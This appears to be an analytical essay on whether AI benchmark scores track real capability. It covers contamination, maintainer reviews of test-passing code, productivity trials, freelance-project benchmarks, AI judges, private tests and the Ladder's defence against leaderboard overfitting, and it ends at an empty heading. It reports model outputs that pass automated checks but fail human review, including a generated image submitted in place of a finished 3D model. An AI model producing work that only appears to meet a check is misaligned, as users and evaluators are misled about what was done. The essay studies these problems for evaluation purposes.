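Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem to have little in common, so a developer who improves it gets gains on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

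The record of early language models suggests that gains in one area carry over to others. Training on general web text made these models better at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems. But developers now buy practice tasks for particular industries, which suggests that each area needs its own training, since a developer that could improve everything at once would have less reason to buy them. This evidence is not decisive, because practice in one industry may also help in others.

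Training a model separately in law, medicine and programming can produce a real improvement in each field, so score gains that come from separate training are not necessarily inflated. Scores rise faster than capability if the training covers the prominent tests in each field but not the rest of the field.

Developers can prepare a model for many tests at once without meaning to. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only general training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving the models no credit for these questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. That penalty is harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. Still, a large collection of web text can contain many benchmarks, and training on it could raise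 all their scores together.

Scores might also rise together because benchmarks resemble each other, in which case the common factor would partly reflect skill at taking tests. Most benchmarks give the model complete instructions and a task with an answer that a program can check. A model that gets better under these conditions could score higher in every subject without becoming much better at a job where the instructions are vague and nobody knows the right answer.

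The explanations make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

| New observation | One general ability | Preparation for every prominent test | Skill at the shared format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions in the style of a prominent test | Scores hold up | Scores fall if models memorised answers, but not if they practised the style | Scores hold up |
| An unusual skill, tested in the usual format | Strong models do well | Strong models may do badly | Strong models do well |
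| Work with vague instructions and no quick check | Strong models do well | Depends on how closely the preparation resembled the work | Strong models may do badly |

All three could be true to some extent. An unusual test is the best way to tell general ability from preparation for prominent benchmarks, but telling it from test-taking skill requires results outside the usual format.

### Tests that developers were unlikely to prepare for

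Most of METR's tasks are private, so its time horizons offer a partial check on the combined score. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from a single benchmark. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks also involve software.

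This suggests that the combined score contains information about ability on tasks developers could not easily train for. However, the combined score and the horizon both rose steadily over time, and a model's release date alone would have predicted its horizon fairly well. The comparison with single benchmarks is also uneven, because some benchmarks had results for only a few of the same models.

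Haznitrama and colleagues moved further from the usual benchmark subjects by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model identifies the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same box twice, and in the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. They gave the tests to ten models, all released before this new benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the results and the models' average scores on 11 standard benchmarks.

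If developers had only prepared for prominent benchmarks, there would be no particular reason to expect strong models to do well on these tests. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the correlation is probably real but may be much weaker than 0.86. The tests are also not entirely new to AI, since psychologists have used versions of them for decades and the picture puzzles came from a public dataset. However, a program generated the text puzzles for the study.

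The overall correlation also hides some odd failures. Scores on the picture puzzles had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09), though ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. On a version of the box search that used only images, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1, but it scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the boxes. People who could see their previous moves scored about 0.98. The description contained no new information about the game, so GPT-5 could evidently follow the rules but had trouble doing so from images. This weakness would barely show in an average of mostly text-based benchmarks.

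New questions on the same subject are a narrower test than a different benchmark, but they show the effect of memorisation clearly. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to memorise 200 public science questions. Its score on them rose from 62.5% to 100%, above the 84.5% scored by the much stronger GPT-4o-mini. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

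The memorising model also improved on new questions. It would have got only 53% of them right before training, so it gained 21 points on those and 37.5 on the memorised ones. By that measure, more than half of the gain carried over, even though the training was about as narrow as possible. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few new questions, and leading models may respond differently.

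Some evaluators avoid fixed questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress newly published text. The better a model predicts the next words, the less space it needs to store the text. The articles did not exist when the model was trained, so this method protects well against leaked answers. However, predicting an article is quite different from fixing a program or advising a client.

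Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. It also acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the real gap is larger. Comparisons between models can detect this kind of uneven gaming, but not inflation that affects all developers equally.

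Epoch AI has proposed looking for more uncontaminated benchmarks of unusual skills and checking whether scores on them follow the common factor. Two difficulties are that outsiders do not know which skills are unusual for a model, because they have not seen its training data, and that tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from repeated attempts, and reported that they struggled. The low scores would be evidence against the idea of a general ability if models with much higher scores elsewhere did no better at the game than weaker ones, but alone they may only show that the test is hard.

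## Do gains on benchmarks appear in real work?

Some studies rely on the people who would have to use an AI system's work to grade it, rather than on an answer key. These people often have standards that a grading program doesn't check. For example, a code change that fixes a bug can be too untidy to keep, and an advertisement of the right length can embarrass the client.

### Code that passes the tests

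In March 2026, METR published a study in which four open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. Together, these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Most of the changes had already passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each one and, if not, why. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI.

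They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds over time. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR counted as accepted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

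The 68% figure for human changes is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. But there is still a gap across that range. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply an average automated score of about 58% and an average unadjusted acceptance rate of about 23%. The gap between the automated score and the adjusted acceptance rate would then be about 16 points if the true figure for human changes were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

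Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The second kind of failure is weaker evidence about what a model can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply, and this favoured the models.

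### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap would not affect the comparison of rates, but METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 pp a year more slowly than the automated score. This is much weaker evidence than the gap itself, as the results for different models and projects show:

| Changes included | Average gap (pp) | Growth of the gap (pp a year) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
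| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap is large in every row, but it ranges from growing quickly to shrinking. For scikit-learn, acceptance seems to have been catching up.

The first two rows imply that the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18, so acceptance rose an estimated two-thirds as fast as the score. Given the standard error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to slightly above 1, so the two could have risen at the same rate.

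Restricting the sample to models that led the field when they came out removes only GPT-5, which wrote worse code than Anthropic's models. Without it, the estimated growth falls to 4.1 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to +28. With only four models, the estimate is too imprecise to show much about whether acceptance kept pace among the best models.

METR also converted both results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automated tests but only 8 minutes according to the maintainers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 4 minutes and 2 minutes. The horizon appears to grow more slowly when maintainers judge the work, but METR itself finds that difference hard to take seriously. Most of the tasks are short, and the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months.

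The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, and says their results raise serious questions about the benchmark's validity. The results do so if one reads the score as the share of real issues that a model can resolve unaided. The researchers were more cautious about the trend. They had tested one harness on one benchmark, the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and some maintainers may have recognised the old human fixes. The researchers also warned that models newer than Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

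### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

Programmers usually supervise the model, correct it and sometimes give up on it, rather than hand over an issue and accept whatever comes back. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the effect of AI in these conditions. The trial, also for METR, involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

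The programmers listed tasks that they planned to do anyway, 246 in all, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. The researchers estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1,

and corrected for differences in difficulty using the programmers' own estimates. With AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

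This result contradicted the forecasts. The programmers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, and economists 39%. After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. But the projects in the trial averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers knew things about them that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Experts are also hardest to help when they work on code they know well. Becker and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

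In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long a task had taken.

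A study can miss most of AI's benefit if participants leave out tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose that a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and that AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 25%. If the programmer leaves 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, only 10 of the remaining 60 benefit, and the measured saving is about 8%.

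METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. The change for the returning programmers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is more than chance would usually produce if the two estimates are independent, though six of the original 16 are missing from the second. This change suggests that the tools became more useful during 2025, as scores also rose, but the second figure is too uncertain to show whether usefulness rose as fast as scores.

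The programmers who refused were turning down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing, so they clearly valued AI, though some may have valued it for making the work more pleasant. Self-reported time savings are a poor substitute for a trial. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites a survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity, but the programmers in the first trial had also felt faster while working more slowly.

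### Paid freelance projects

AI developers have put most effort into programming, in both training and testing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, product design, music and data analysis. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, most of them through the website Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

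The AI system gets the client's instructions and files. For each project, three human graders compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 18% of all results contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete.

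The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every result that the graders had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard against wrongly accepted work.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model.

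Some of the gain came from the harness and the budget rather than from better models. For the July tests, the Center gave each system a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for improvement. The Manus result came from a less generous setup. Customers can use a review loop like this too, so the gain may still be real. However, the $150 limit is not far below the $200 that the median project had cost.

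### When a grader falls behind the models

The Center also tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about 3% of the results from four older systems, as the human graders had. Then it applied the judge to two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
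| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

From the older systems to GPT-5.5, the judge's score rose by about 15 points and the human score by 3. For Opus 4.8, the judge's score rose by about 16 points and the human score by 5. The judge's score therefore rose three to five times as much as the human score, which matches the pattern sceptics of benchmarks describe, in which progress is real but scores rise faster.

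There is no sign that either developer had trained its model against this judge. The newer models may have produced work that looked better than it was. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are bad at that. So a gap can appear because the grader can no longer assess the work properly, even when nobody is preparing for the test.

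The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. As with ImageNet, a correct ranking is weak evidence of the size of the gains.

### How the rise compares with other tests

Human-graded scores on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, have not obviously lagged behind scores on conventional benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on its index, and Anthropic lists the model at 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index.

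The second rise is about 2.5 in log-odds. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model 16 points more capable should gain 16 times a benchmark's slope in log-odds, which is 1.3 for a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 3.4 for one with ARC-AGI's. The rise on the freelance projects falls between the two, so the models improved at them about as much as their scores on conventional benchmarks would suggest. This estimate is rough because GPT-5's 1.7% represents four successful projects and Fable 5.1 probably benefited from a better harness.

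The freelance score rose even more over the next two months. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on seven of the tests Anthropic published, and the last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise (pp) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 | 1.17 |
| AutomationBench (office software) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 | 0.84 |
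| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 | 0.70 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 | 0.41 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 | 0.20 |

The score on paid projects rose more than the others in both units, so the choice of unit matters less than usual here. However, a test that starts near zero has more room to rise. A score can also stay near zero for years while the work improves from hopeless to almost acceptable, and then jump.

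But AA-Briefcase is also meant to represent professional work, and scores on it rose least. The same test also rates models by comparing their work in pairs, and on that measure Fable 5.2 was slightly behind Opus 5.5, which scored only half as high on the freelance projects. Tests of "real work" evidently don't all measure the same skill.

### A measure of real work is still a benchmark

The Remote Labor Index guards against test preparation by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private and using human graders, who are harder to fool than a program. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

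Specialisation is more plausible. Ten projects are public, along with a description of the categories and the grading standard. A developer could hire freelancers on the same website, buy similar projects from them and train on those, without seeing any test items. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, so this would cost very little by the standards of AI development. No published evidence shows that Anthropic did this. But it now includes the score in its launch table, so the result matters more than it did when the best system scored 2.5%.

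Unlike memorising old bug fixes, training on freelance projects would probably make a model better at the work being tested. But the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that need conversation with a client or cooperation with a team. Its makers acknowledge that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work it leaves out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar tests to go along with practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

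The projects also cast some doubt on using task length as a general measure of capability. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that AI is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, the Center found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

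### Tasks from ordinary jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, which includes designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In February, an Epoch AI researcher had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI and found that it failed all of them.

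A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither new model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two ranked highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Like METR's maintainer study, this is better evidence that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work than that the gap is growing. The February tasks and standards were different, and going from failing everything to meeting two-thirds of the criteria could be either fast or slow progress.

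In a much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined how widely the gains are spread. They took more than 6,000 written tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. They found that progress was mostly broad and gradual. There was little evidence of the pattern one would expect if developers improved their models only where benchmarks existed, which is sudden jumps in a few kinds of task and little change elsewhere.

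This is some of the best evidence that the gains extend beyond prominent tests, because no developer could easily prepare for thousands of tasks from hundreds of occupations. It covers only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it leaves out meetings, work with machinery and most of the parts of a job that are hard to describe.

### Problems that had no answer

A developer can't train a model on the answer to a question that nobody has answered. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space in a regular way without stretching anything by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to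 know whether every such rule keeps some smaller flat slice of the space, other than the single point at the origin, within itself.

An internal Claude model constructed a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, which passed three proof-checking programs. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem, because a proof checker would accept a correct proof of an easier one.

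In late 2026, AI systems also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The result implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, even though its formula closely resembles that of the determinant, which is easy to compute.

Contamination in the usual sense cannot explain either result. The training data surely contained useful techniques, including earlier counterexamples for more general spaces, but a human mathematician would have read those too. If developers trained their models on mathematics with known answers, the training evidently also helped with problems whose answers were unknown. Rising scores in mathematics therefore reflect more than memorised solutions.

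These results show what a system can do at its best, not how often it succeeds. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving any open problem and a developer tries it on 1,000 of them. It should solve about two and fail at the rest, and the public will hear about the two. To turn such successes into a score, we would need to know how many problems the developers attempted and how much computation they used. Without that information, two breakthroughs in a month are also poor evidence about the speed of progress, because famous problems vary enormously and nobody can measure their difficulty in advance.

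How much people contribute also varies. In November, the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) described a solution by a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude. This result shows what an expert and a model can do together, but their contributions are hard to separate.

Open mathematical problems, like benchmark tasks, are stated completely, and a program can check a formal proof. Many jobs have neither a complete statement of the task nor an automatic check. In the same season that AI settled questions generations of mathematicians had failed to answer, the leading public models could not meet a research organisation's standard for graphics and short articles. The mathematical result came from an unreleased model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the contrast fits what Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,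 calls jagged ability. He considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### Business use and profits

Some signs of AI's capability are visible in the economy. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of all changes on GitHub, and Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark successes. They attribute this partly to the use of tests that are easy to grade and to training aimed at those tests.

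Slow adoption is weak evidence that the models lack ability, because a company with a capable model still has to connect it to company data, check its output, get legal approval and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Speeding up one step may also save little time overall. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a new feature and AI halves it, the feature arrives only 15% sooner, and that saving shrinks or disappears if the code waits longer for review.

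Profits are an even less direct measure of AI capability. If a company and its competitors all cut their costs with AI, the company may have to lower its prices, so its customers get the benefit and its profit hardly changes. It may also spend this year's savings on reorganising the work. Companies need months to put a model into use, so this year's profits partly reflect last year's models.

Fast adoption would not prove much about capability either, since companies also buy things because their rivals have them. Economic figures become more informative over several years, or when a company introduces AI in some offices before others and compares the results.

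## Can better benchmark design keep scores and capability together?

Benchmark designers cannot control how much money depends on scores, but they can reduce how much test-specific work raises them. In the stylised example with two kinds of effort, capability's share of a score gain rose from 20% to 50% when g, the number of points that a unit of test-specific effort adds, fell from 2 to 1. Most proposals for better benchmarks try to lower g.

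### Private test items

Keeping the test items secret removes the easiest way to raise a score, because developers can't train on answers they have never seen. The protection is incomplete, because the questions usually pass through the developer's servers, and a developer that knows the test format can specialise in it without seeing any questions.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and run their tests, which let it discover that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Users of a private benchmark have to trust the organiser's checks.

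*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues, uses a simulation to compare public tests with private ones and see what difference secrecy makes, since nobody can run that experiment on the real AI industry. The simulation lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

### A simulated AI market

The simulation has six developers, one of which releases open-weight models. Each developer has a level between 0 and 1 in six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out long tasks with software tools). Every round, a developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. It directs 80% of the research at the abilities it believes benchmarks reward and 20% at those its customers need. Quadrupling the research budget only doubles the improvement.

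The evaluator starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more. Each benchmark is a weighted mix of the six abilities. Clinical Reasoning, for example, is 65% knowledge and 20% reasoning. Developers never see the exact weights and have to infer them from their scores. The evaluator publishes each developer's best result to date, so a published score can never fall.

Fifty-one groups of customers, including programmers and hospitals, choose a developer partly by the leaderboard and partly by experience. A press outlet reports score gains and harmful incidents, and bad publicity makes customers consider rival developers. A regulator follows the incidents and the press, and can respond with anything from voluntary commitments to audits and sanctions.

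Venture capitalists, companies, governments and foundations then decide how much to give each developer. In the version that runs on fixed rules, none of these funders uses benchmark scores directly. A corporate investor, for example, divides its money in proportion to

market share × media mood × (1 − incident risk).

Scores still attract money, because customers who trust the leaderboard move to the top developers and the press reports large gains. In a second version, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and these funders can see the leaderboard. The researchers label the assumption that capital responds to scores "stipulated", meaning they chose it without direct evidence.

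They define the gap on each benchmark as

gap = published score − matched satisfaction.

A customer's satisfaction is the developer's true ability, weighted by what that customer needs. The matched average gives more weight to large customer groups and to groups whose needs resemble the benchmark's mix of abilities.

Suppose a developer's ability is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge. A benchmark that is 70% reasoning and 30% knowledge gives the developer 0.74. Customers who need both equally get 0.70, so there is a gap of 0.04 even though nobody has cheated or memorised anything. Such a gap can appear whenever benchmarks and customers weight the abilities differently. The researchers chose both sets of weights, so the gap is partly built into their model. Reasoning has an average weight of about 26% in their 13 benchmarks and 18% in customers' needs.

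### Why private tests sometimes widened the gap

When the evaluator made every benchmark private, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models and on 9 in the rule-based runs. It widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in all ten runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model.

The reason is that a private test in the simulation measures a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. The change in the gap is

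Δgap = c · (w_private − w_public),

where c is the list of a developer's abilities and the two w's are the lists of weights. The dot means that each ability is multiplied by its change in weight and the results are added up. On Clinical Reasoning, the private version moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning. Developers are stronger at reasoning, because the benchmarks as a whole reward it more. If a developer has 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge, moving 10% of the weight raises its score by 0.02. Its customers are no more satisfied than before, so the gap widens.

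In a control condition, the private tests had the same mix of abilities as the public ones. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. So the change came from the different mix, and secrecy alone had no consistent effect.

The researchers also scored the same finished models under both sets of weights. In the rule-based version, the change in weights alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, so the private tests had hardly changed the models themselves. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that secrecy will redirect developers' efforts, although the rule-based developers could not tell which tests were private and so could not respond to the secrecy.

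Whether a benchmark's gap widens depends on the researchers' choices. When a test of expert knowledge was among the opening benchmarks, the gaps on Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When the researchers measured satisfaction only among customers with strong safety needs, four of the 13 results switched between narrowing and widening. The simulation also combines leaked answers, practice with the format and differences in content into a single number, so it can't show how well secrecy protects against any one of them.

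Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses and write that the simulation "predicts no real market". An evaluator that writes a private set can easily act on one hypothesis by checking that the set tests the same mix of skills as the public one, much as the GSM1k team checked that its new mathematics problems matched the old ones.

### Replacing the items regularly

An organiser can instead publish its questions and replace them every few months. Memorised answers stop helping once the questions change, and outsiders can check the retired questions for mistakes. This is expensive if experts write the questions. At Heiner's estimate of $15,000 for a good programming task, replacing 500 tasks every quarter would cost $30 million a year.

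New items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the organiser has to retest older models to measure progress across versions. Replacing items doesn't stop a developer from training a model on the same style of question, which was enough to raise scores on unseen MuSR problems.

Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, for which people keep writing new questions designed to make the current best model fail, so the test should get harder as models improve. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, though the proof doesn't show that it always will.

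### The Ladder

Each score a leaderboard returns reveals something about the hidden answers, even when nobody leaks them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, an entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. These lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 random lists should produce a leaderboard score of about 61%, but the entrant would still get about 50% on new questions.

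The Ladder is a set of rules for revealing less:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser scores it privately on the hidden items.
3. If the score beats the entrant's published best by more than the step size, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

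Here is how five entries in a row might fare:

| Entry | Private score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 81% |

The entrant can't tell whether the fourth entry was slightly or much worse than the third, or that the fifth was better. This defeats the random attack because the entrant learns nothing new from most of the lists, and each rise in the record makes the next improvement less likely. Small real gains will still show up once they add up to more than a step.

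Blum and Hardt prove that after k entries on a test with n items, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, their attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n). The number of entries therefore matters far less under the Ladder, but halving its guaranteed error takes eight times as many items. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a randomised version that needs only about 5.7 times as many.

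These guarantees are weak for benchmarks of the usual size. With 500 items and 100 entries, Blum and Hardt's full formula guarantees only that the error is below about 42 percentage points, with 95% confidence, even at the best step size. In their experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt propose a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically. A new entry must beat the current best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. If the two systems' results differ on a tenth of 500 tasks, the new one must score about 1.4 points higher. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, and the final ranking hardly changed. That contest had shown little sign of overfitting, so the replay suggests that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting is low, but not that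 it would correct a ranking distorted by overfitting.

An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a developer entered 27 variants under different code names, the benchmark would need about 27 times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious design that tracks each place on the leaderboard instead of each entrant, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

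The Ladder also requires the organiser to hold the answers and control the scoring. It can't help when developers run a public benchmark themselves before a launch, which is how they get many of the scores they announce.

### The same preparation for everyone

Another approach is to let developers prepare for the test but try to cancel out the advantage. Before testing, the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on examples of the task, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did. A developer that has already trained on similar examples should then gain little over one that hasn't, so it has less reason to spend money on such training.

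*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt listed on ML Anthology, states a further benefit in its title, which is that equal preparation brings rankings on different tests closer together.

The evaluator must be able to train each model, which is easy with open-weight models but often impossible with commercial ones. Someone also has to pay for the training. The biggest drawback is that the score measures what the model could do after more training, rather than what the product on sale can do now. That is useful to a researcher comparing methods but less so to a customer who will use the model as it is. The extra training may also teach a weaker model real skills, as it may have done in Wang and Heckel's experiment, and so hide a difference that customers would notice.

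### Audit trails

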